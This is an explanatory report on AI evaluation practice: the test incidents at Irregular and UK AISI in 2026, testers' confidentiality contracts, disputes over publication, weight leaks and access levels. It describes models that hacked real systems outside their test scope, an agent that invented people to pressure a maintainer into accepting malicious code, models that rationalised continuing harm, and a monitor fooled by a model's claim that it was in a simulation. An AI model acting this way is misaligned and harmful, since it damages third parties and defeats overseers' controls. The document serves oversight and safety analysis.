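Anthropic's first review, in July, covered the 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent did the search because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had too many transcripts for people to read. In August, while collecting transcripts to send to METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task.

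Constantin's report places the incidents in May, and Anthropic first dated its earliest to April, but the January case suggests that the vendor's problem began earlier. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, so some of Irregular's tests had probably been open to the internet, at least on and off, for about six months before anybody noticed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones.

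A search in which Claude checks Claude could miss incidents if the reviewer believes the reasoning it reads. When Anthropic tested one type of automated monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was happening. The large search did find the Mythos 5 case, though, and its first stage looked for internet addresses, a check that doesn't depend on a model's explanations.

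In July, Anthropic was still discussing an outside review with METR. The two have since signed an agreement for METR to investigate for eight weeks, which they can extend. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and can talk to Anthropic employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it. As of 20 October, METR had published Senate testimony on AI agent incidents and a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, but no findings on these four cases.

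### How much the models were to blame

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation and had carried out the exercise as instructed. Irregular similarly said the case showed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in.

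Anthropic has since withdrawn part of its explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with changes that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

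Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July, but when the researchers replayed that moment, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by luck.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran newer models through them. In an exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The models always said they thought they were in a simulation before doing harm, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

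This evidence weakens Irregular's claim about the models, since some were more willing than others to continue. But it doesn't excuse Irregular. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. A better-behaved model would have made Irregular's mistake less harmful, but the models were being tested partly because nobody knew how well they would behave.

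### The UK institute's test, which was online on purpose

In the last week of July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, in tests that it had deliberately connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), a model acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

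In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

That 8% is hundreds of times Irregular's rate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The institute counted every out-of-scope action in one difficult exercise, while Irregular's figure covers many simulations, most of which may have been easy to solve without leaving them. In some of the institute's runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible without going out of bounds. Still, the comparison suggests that a live connection is much more dangerous when the task is very hard. Anthropic also found that models went outside the simulation after failing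 to reach their intended target.

The institute's case also bears on whether a false belief explains the Irregular incidents. In its instructions, the institute did not tell the models that they were offline. It named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but Mythos 5 still went out of bounds. However, the institute did not specify how the models could use the open internet, and it says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

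The institute was better than Irregular at noticing the problem. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published a report the next day that named both developers' models. Being a government body with no paying clients to lose may have made this easier. The institute published its full account seven days after discovering the problem, about as fast as Anthropic had, and in this case the tester itself made the disclosure.

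AISI's follow-up has also been more visible. It scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 acted as it did. It also planned to have METR review the incident independently.

### What the testers and developers changed

Irregular switched off the affected test and reviewed its logs. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that the company then cut off all internet access for the models it tests and doesn't plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them. In its own post, Irregular promised more manual review of what models do, an internal team to challenge its security assumptions, and a fresh check of invented names before every run, because someone can register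 a matching domain after a test is written. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the company gave few details of how it had fixed the original problem.

Irregular argued that these tests are difficult to monitor because a hacking exercise consists of behaviour that ordinary security tools flag as suspicious. That is a fair point about judging what a model is doing, but when a test is meant to be offline, any connection to an outside address is a much simpler warning sign. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

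**Anthropic** stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them by 31 August, when it set out new rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before each evaluation.
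- The model first tries to break out of the test environment, under close human supervision, so that the tester can find weak points.
- The tester checks that the exercise can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere.
- Instructions say what the model may attack, and tell it not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is none.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

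The change to the instructions is small but may matter a good deal. A model told it has no internet can treat any real website as fake, but that reasoning doesn't work if the model has been told to stay off the internet. Anthropic admitted that the security work it began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests were over. It now runs a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to probe or leave a test environment before they take effect.

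These rules also add work for outside testers. Irregular can manage a supervised escape attempt and constant monitoring, but they could burden a small research group, at least in hacking tests.

**OpenAI** said on 4 August that it would review how it handles outside testing over the following weeks. The review was to cover how it agrees the scope of a test, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, how testers protect credentials, when a test must stop, and how testers report incidents. Incident reporting is the most useful of these topics when several clients share one vendor. OpenAI had been lucky that another client found the fault and that Irregular passed on the news within two days.

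**UK AISI** paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during tests and changed how it designs tests, and that it was resuming most of its evaluations.

Testers will probably need some internet access again, because real attackers use it and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic would allow internet access for an unreleased model only where it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. The UK institute is building controls that limit which outside systems models can reach. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, told Semafor that existing best practice may no longer be enough. The UK case supports this better than Irregular's, where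 existing practice would have worked if anyone had checked.

Irregular promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper does not appear to have been published by early December. It could include how many of Irregular's tests had been connected to the internet and for how long, which none of the five disclosures included.

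## What testers' contracts forbid and who decides on publication

Irregular let each of its four clients decide when to disclose that client's own incidents. Irregular's contracts with them are secret, as are nearly all contracts between AI developers and outside testers. The main exception is a set of excerpts that OpenAI attached to its November 2025 post on external testing. They show what a tester may not reveal without permission and how it can get that permission.

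OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative" and has cut some of the text. They seem to come from more than one contract, since two passages call the tester a "Supplier", while another refers to a "Researcher" and uses different defined terms throughout. The supplier and researcher passages differ on whether a tester needs permission to publish results about a model that anyone can use.

### What counts as confidential

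The supplier wording requires a tester to keep confidential nearly everything it learns on the job, including any information about OpenAI's finances, customers, products, technology or research that OpenAI provides or the tester can access while working. The tester may use this information only to do the work for OpenAI. Taken literally, this would stop a tester from using what it learned at OpenAI to improve a test it runs for Google, though OpenAI would struggle to detect a breach.

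The tester's own work product is confidential too, so a team may not be free to show anyone the scores from a test it designed and ran. A separate clause gives the team a right to use its work for research, publication and teaching, on OpenAI's conditions.

OpenAI treats its "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with their outputs and anything a tester makes or discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. The definition also covers individual versions and snapshots. A result can therefore stop being confidential under this definition once OpenAI launches the model, but a result about a snapshot that OpenAI never launches remains confidential.

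The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so a tester who signed it can't tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the report unless OpenAI allows it. OpenAI sometimes does. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. If another evaluator's report has no such note, readers can't conclude that OpenAI didn't review it.

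### Permission to publish

A supplier may publish its work for noncommercial purposes if OpenAI has given written clearance for any confidential information in the text and written approval for the publication. The approval is required even when the model is already public.

OpenAI says in the body of its post that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The clause does not limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply, so OpenAI could refuse without giving a reason, or never reply, without breaching it. No refusal has been publicly reported, and OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after review. This is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't block reports, because a tester whose report it had blocked could not say so.

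The wording for researchers is looser. It exempts noncommercial publications from confidentiality if OpenAI approved them in writing or if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available.

OpenAI described much the same rule when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers in 2025. Evaluators could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model, but results from testing before release were under NDA or needed prior approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI was more permissive, indicating that evaluators could publish without its approval after release. But it said only that it intended to share its model with evaluators, and it preferred not to name them, so outsiders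 can't check its answer. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing of the model in question before release.

### Exceptions and the two-year limit

Both wordings include the usual NDA exceptions for information that becomes public through no fault of the tester, that the tester already had, or that it properly received from someone else. After a press leak, a tester could repeat what the newspaper printed, but would probably breach the contract by adding that its own tests had found the same thing.

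The researcher wording also exempts information that people in the tester's organisation work out independently, without access to the confidential version. An evaluator could use this by having one team work on unreleased models and another on public ones. METR's habit of telling only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model would help it show that the team working on public models knew nothing about it.

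A researcher may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This covers responding to a subpoena, but would not cover testifying before a legislature by invitation or calling a regulator unprompted. The published excerpts contain no exception for voluntary reports to a government, though the full agreements may.

Under the researcher wording, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses each piece of information. On those terms, evaluators who tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 in the summer of 2024 would have been free to discuss it in the summer of 2026, long after the decisions about o1 had been made. It is also unclear when the two years begin for something the tester found, since OpenAI never "disclosed" it in the ordinary sense.

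Trade secrets are exempt from the limit for as long as they remain trade secrets. In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method clearly qualifies. A finding that an early model lied to its users is more doubtful, although a developer could argue that it reveals something about how the model was trained. If the two sides disagreed, a court would decide, and a small nonprofit that guessed wrong would be liable.

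### What happens to a finding of deception

Suppose an evaluator tests an early version of an OpenAI model and finds that it deceives users, for example by falsely reporting that it has run software checks. What the evaluator can publish depends on what OpenAI does next.

If OpenAI releases the same version in summer, a supplier still needs written approval to publish. A researcher seems free to publish, because the wording of the researcher's terms depends on which version produced the result, not when the test took place. But OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute put all results from the pre-release period under NDA, so a cautious researcher would rerun the test on the public model and publish the new result.

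Rerunning the test on the public model works only if the deception is visible from outside. The rerun may show nothing if the evidence was in the model's hidden reasoning, as it was in Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, or appeared with the safeguards off.

If OpenAI trains the deception out and releases only the changed version, the public never gets the early snapshot, so both wordings keep the finding confidential. The evaluator can truthfully report that the new version is honest, but not that its predecessor deceived people. If the new version is still deceptive, the evaluator can report this but must leave out that OpenAI had known for months, a fact that matters a great deal for judging the company.

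Developers sometimes agree to publish such findings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version because of how much it schemed and deceived. Publishing that advice reflects well on Anthropic, but Anthropic decided whether to include it.

If OpenAI shelves the model, the evaluator never gets a public version to retest. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests. An evaluator of a shelved model could repeat what the developer had announced, but would need written approval to add any evidence. Without approval, the evaluator would have to wait two years, and even then OpenAI could call the finding a trade secret. No outside tester's findings about GPT-6.1 Astra are public, and it is not known whether any outsider found deception in it.

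A shelved model can still matter even though no customer will use it, because its developer may keep using it internally and the next model may come from similar training. Newer agreements leave the same gap. Transluce, which started a six-week pilot inside OpenAI in December 2026, is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the model's developers will read them.

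### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur whose company was an OpenAI customer, joined the red team for GPT-4 in autumn 2022. He described the testing a year later in a thread on X, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. By his account, the team had about 30 members, perhaps half of them active, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. He tested the model for two months, partly in a helpful-only version. A later version was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, but it still answered when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

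Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch but that the company was nowhere near solving the problem of controlling such models. Dissatisfied with what he heard about its plans, he consulted friends in AI safety research, who suggested he go to the board. The director he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. A fellow red-teamer whom Labenz had consulted then told OpenAI's staff, who removed Labenz from the team, saying he had been talking to people outside the company. He adds that the director, having heard he was guilty of indiscretions, later wrote to him that the board would look into the matter internally.

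This account is detailed, but it comes from only one side. OpenAI's stated reason for removing Labenz was a breach of confidence, though his approach to the board could also explain it. The friends were certainly outsiders, but a director is not, and telling a member of OpenAI's board about the company's own model doesn't seem like a leak. Labenz went through outsiders because he evidently knew of no official way to reach the board.

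A developer could easily give testers a way to take concerns to its leadership, and the newer agreements partly do this. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to its Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. If Labenz had had such a right in 2022, he could have reported his concerns without consulting anyone outside OpenAI.

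### Epoch AI and the funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems. Epoch commissioned the problems from mathematicians and kept them private so that models could not learn the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had funded the work.

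In January 2025 an anonymous user on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems to Epoch's dataset had not known that OpenAI funded it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing either the funding or OpenAI's access to much of the dataset until around the time of the o3 launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake by not negotiating harder for the right to tell contributors. He wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

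Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch was holding back. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than in OpenAI's December test, but the drop is poor evidence of cheating. The released model was a different version with less computing power, and Epoch had also changed the set of problems.

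The secrecy still did damage. Some mathematicians wrote problems for a client they might have turned down, and for several weeks readers believed no AI company was involved in the benchmark. Epoch could probably have prevented most of this with one sentence in its original paper. The supplier wording that OpenAI published ten months later still made the terms of the agreement confidential, and one of the terms readers most need to know is who pays for the work.

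### The dispute over publication in 2026

By September 2026, the two largest American developers had promised outside evaluators more freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" within days. Both promises concerned embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months and see far more than testers who have only an access token.

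On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Four days later OpenAI set out its own principles, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay for fixes is compatible with full editorial control if it has an end date.

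On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

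Stan (2026) summarizes the report in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* and adds that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Neither article names the evaluators or lists the terms they refused.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and findings and decided what to publish. For the time being, it kept the right to check and approve reports by firms new to its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had cut a lot.

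Anthropic's answer does not match its terms with METR, a partner it had worked with several times over the previous year. A week after the Reuters story, METR published a short review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, METR's conclusions did not change, and METR expected different terms in future. Anthropic may have been describing how it behaved, or the terms it was about to offer.

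OpenAI's reply also seems to conflict with the 2025 excerpts, which require suppliers to get approval for any publication. The company may have changed its policy, or it may still require paid testers to get approval while giving embedded evaluators better terms. Stan also says Reuters saw a contract that let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Those terms would be far more generous than any now public, and Stan does not identify the developers using them.

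### What evaluators accepted

The agreements that followed show the outcome of the talks, at least for the evaluators who signed. METR's next assessment of Anthropic, on how much AI speeds up the company's own research, appeared on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information but, as far as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the terms, could not veto the conclusions. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

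Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI has a more unusual rule. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects the company from careless remarks and rumours, and may let employees speak more freely. It also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm something true but awkward. Apollo can report the refusal, but that gives readers only a hint of the information withheld.

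| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's supplier wording, 2025 | Refuse any publication | Nothing about the terms without permission |
| Anthropic and METR, review of the August 2026 risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | That the veto existed and Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Anthropic and METR, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | That it did so, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
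| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused confirmations limit the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Request redactions, and keep internal-only models out of the report | The terms, refused requests for access, and whether restrictions mattered |

The evaluators gave up full editorial control as the open letter meant it, because a developer can still remove evidence from their reports. They gained the right to describe the restrictions, which Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to its pilot. It is unclear whether OpenAI can insist on the redactions it has a right to "request". In a dispute with Transluce, a committee of OpenAI's own foundation would make the final decision. That committee is independent of the company's managers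 but not neutral.

OpenAI put conflict disclosures and cool-off periods into its November protocols to respond to the fear that evaluators will move to competitors. These measures address that fear better than control over reports does, because a dishonest evaluator would pass on secrets privately rather than in a publication the company can read first.

### Is the secrecy justified?

Developers give three main reasons for controlling publication, and they justify different amounts of it.

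Trade secrets are the hardest reason for secrecy to dismiss. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. In METR's November assessment, for example, evidence about how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research would help readers judge how close the company is to automating that research, but would also help competitors speed up their own. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone worried about a race between developers might approve on safety grounds. But readers can't tell whether Anthropic removed a given passage for this reason or because it was embarrassing, and have to rely on METR's description of it.

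Hazardous detail is a good reason to delay publication but usually a poor reason to prevent it permanently, since a developer can fix a weakness in its safeguards. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous indefinitely, but an evaluator can omit them and still report that the model supplied them.

Letting the developer read and comment on a draft is justified because the developer knows its own systems, and an outsider given a few weeks will get things wrong. After feedback from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes that clarified the wording and improved some of the methodology. Anthropic did not need a veto to get these changes. If the two sides still disagree after comments, the developer can publish a reply.

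None of these reasons justifies hiding the contract's terms. Disclosing who paid, who reviewed the draft and whether the reviewer could block publication would not help an attacker and would barely help a competitor.

Secrecy also does more harm in AI than in a field with settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for outsiders to rely on judgements whose basis they cannot see. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on them. An accountant's opinion on a company's books is useful without the receipts because accounting has agreed rules and accountants are liable for breaking them, but AI evaluators do not yet have such rules or liability.

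METR's experience supports her argument. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. When experts who have seen the evidence disagree about what it means, a report that gives only their conclusion omits most of what an outside expert would want to check.

Control over publication can also affect a report before anyone redacts it. Evaluators depend on developers for future access, so they may leave out a paragraph they expect a developer to dispute. A statement that the company made no redactions doesn't rule this out. METR seems to resist this pressure fairly well, since it has published unwelcome facts about the terms it works under, but a vendor whose income comes from developers has more to lose.

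### Can a tester legally speak out?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars an AI developer from punishing certain staff for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Catastrophic risk means roughly the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a model that lies about running software checks would not meet that threshold on its own.

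SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator may do the same work, but as a contractor or another organization's employee, and the definition does not mention contractors. SB 1047, the broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, so legislators had a model for including them. SB 53 therefore probably does not protect most outside testers. A red-teamer whom a developer pays directly might argue that they legally count as an employee, because California makes it hard to classify workers as contractors, but settling that would take a lawsuit. An unpaid volunteer would have an even weaker case.

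An OpenAI employee who takes a worry to Apollo also seems to have no protection under SB 53, because the law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to an embedded evaluator. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but an assessor would need to know whom to ask for, and this wouldn't help an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

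Federal law gives testers a little more protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives individuals, including contractors, immunity from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Building a deceptive model is not in itself illegal, but SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An evaluator who knew that a published claim about such risk was materially false would therefore have a violation to report. The immunity does not clearly protect testers against breach-of-contract claims, and it doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

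European rules are broader. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors, the self-employed and the staff of suppliers, as long as they learned of a breach through their work, and they can't waive this protection by contract. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It is uncertain how far the directive would help an American evaluator who tested an American model in San Francisco. A report of a worrying result that didn't breach the act would not be covered.

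Developers have seldom needed to enforce these contracts in court, because they can withdraw access instead. Labenz lost his place on the red team, and the Sora artists gave up their access knowing they would not be invited back. This would be hard to prevent even with a law that fully protected testers' reports, since a developer can always say it chose a different evaluator for the next model.

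## How much access to give, and to whom

A developer cannot revoke access to a model's weights once someone has downloaded them. Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024 each had weights leak after giving them to approved outsiders.

### Two leaks of model weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and companies could apply to use the models for noncommercial work. Meta reviewed each application and let successful applicants download the weights. About a week later, somebody posted the weights as a torrent on the message board 4chan.

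Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said its approach still balanced responsibility and openness. It later asked some websites to remove the files, but this did little to stop the torrent, which had no central server to shut down. Within two weeks, programmers were running the smallest model on ordinary laptops.

Every approved researcher had a complete copy, so one careless or disloyal person was enough to cause a leak. An application can show that someone does research, but it is little evidence of whether they will keep a file private.

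The damage from the LLaMA leak seems to have been modest. Two US senators warned Meta that criminals could use the model for fraud and malware, but no major crime is publicly known to have involved the leaked copy. In July 2023, only months after the leak, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2. A leak of Claude Mythos Preview's weights would have been far more serious.

Mistral's leak came from a much smaller group. In late January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that Mistral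 had rounded the numbers in the model so that it would run on cheaper computers.

Mistral had approved the customer, but one of the customer's employees, whom Mistral may never have dealt with, leaked the model. Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but he did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the file. Other people went on to build modified versions.

### What a watermark achieves

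Mensch also said that the leaked copy was watermarked. A watermark in a model's weights is a hidden pattern that the owner can recognise later. The owner might shift some weights very slightly according to a secret rule, or train the model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. The visible mark on a Sora clip, by contrast, identifies a video and not the model that made it.

If a suspicious model appears online, the owner can look for the pattern to establish that it is a copy of its own. If every customer received a different pattern, the owner can also work out whose copy leaked. An employee who knows this may be less willing to share the file. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's mark worked or whether the company used it to identify the customer.

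A watermark can help assign blame after a leak, but it doesn't stop anyone copying or running the model. Retraining the model, rounding its numbers again or merging it with another can weaken the mark, although designers try to make marks survive such changes. Even an intact mark only identifies the customer, and doesn't show Mistral whether an employee leaked the file or a thief stole it. Still, watermarks are easy enough to add that they are worth using whenever a developer has to hand over weights.

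### Three levels of access

Outside testers seldom need their own copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues divide what testers need into access to the model, information about it and time to work, then combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, and filters the tester can switch off | The model's standing instructions, topics left out of its training, the design of its filters | At least 20 business days |
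| AL2 | Grey-box: retraining on the tester's own data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' verdicts | Settings, connections to outside tools, detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: reading and changing the model's internal activity, retraining towards any goal, direct access to the filters | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, collections of attack prompts | More than 20 business days |

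AL1 lets testers find dangerous abilities before launch. Testers limited to the public product find them only afterwards, and may still miss some because filters hide them or usage limits prevent enough repeated tests.

AL1 also carries more risk than the term "black-box" suggests. An attacker could immediately use a stolen token for a helpful-only model, and the strangers who used Sora and Mythos Preview only needed to be able to prompt them. Testers at this level also have to learn how the filters work to judge whether they are effective, and that knowledge would help someone trying to bypass them.

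**AL2** lets testers find abilities that ordinary prompts miss. A model may have learned not to show a harmful skill it still has, and a short round of retraining on the tester's data can bring it out. AL2 is especially important for a model that customers will be able to retrain, since they could bring out the same skills.

Word probabilities make rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear. This saves less work when the model could phrase the answer in thousands of ways, since each phrasing has its own probability.

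Some of what could leak from AL2 is the tester's own work. A dataset that strips out a model's refusals, or a record of which prompts the filters missed, could serve as instructions for misuse if a tester stores it badly and others get hold of it. The filters' verdicts are sensitive too, because an attacker who knows how close a prompt came to passing can adjust it and try again.

**AL3** is the access level most likely to reveal that a model is misleading its testers. Tools that read a model's internal activity may show signs of lying or deliberate underperformance even when its answers look normal. Testers can also change that activity and see whether a hidden behaviour emerges. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on models with public weights in which these methods found harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried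 white-box access on a closed model.

AL3 also exposes the most. Detailed information about training data would help a competitor copy the developer's methods, and the attack prompts and filter thresholds would help anyone trying to misuse the model. With enough access to the internals, a dishonest tester might reconstruct some of the weights.

The developers have since moved some way towards AL3. In January no leading developer appeared to have given evaluators more information about training data than AL1 requires, but by November OpenAI had listed training data among the things its embedded assessors might receive. One of the organisations it chose, Goodfire, specialises in studying models' internals.

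### Matching the level to the model

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for small updates, AL2 for models significantly more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 for the largest jumps or for launches that depend on the test results. But a developer learns how big the jump is partly from testing. If it expects a small update and chooses AL1, testers have the least access when a surprise would matter most. The developer could address this by starting at AL1 and giving deeper access when a result looks odd, provided the launch date leaves time for a second round.

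The models that most need deep testing would also do the most harm if leaked. Charnock and colleagues argue that a developer can show testers a model's internals without giving them the weights. They also think the leading companies can now achieve AL2, because contracts and controls already used in other industries can manage its remaining risks. They published this before the thefts and unauthorised access of spring 2026, when outside companies handled even simple access badly. But those failures are a stronger reason to improve control of accounts than to make tests shallower, because a stolen black-box token does the same harm whether or not another tester can see word probabilities.

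The three kinds of access can't fully replace one another. A tester with every document but no view of the internals may still miss a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. A tester who has only a week can make little use of deep access. A developer worried about its trade secrets could still give generous access to the model but few documents.

Giving testers more time probably adds less security risk than giving them other kinds of access, but the developer's staff have to supervise them for longer, and the launch may slip. The model may also change so much during 20 business days that the testers have studied something different from what the public gets.

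Developers can sometimes answer a tester's question without sending the evidence. When METR tested one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI confirmed that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. METR had to trust the answer, but it received no internal report that could leak.

### How probabilities reveal a model's size

Word probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. A language model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table to produce a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

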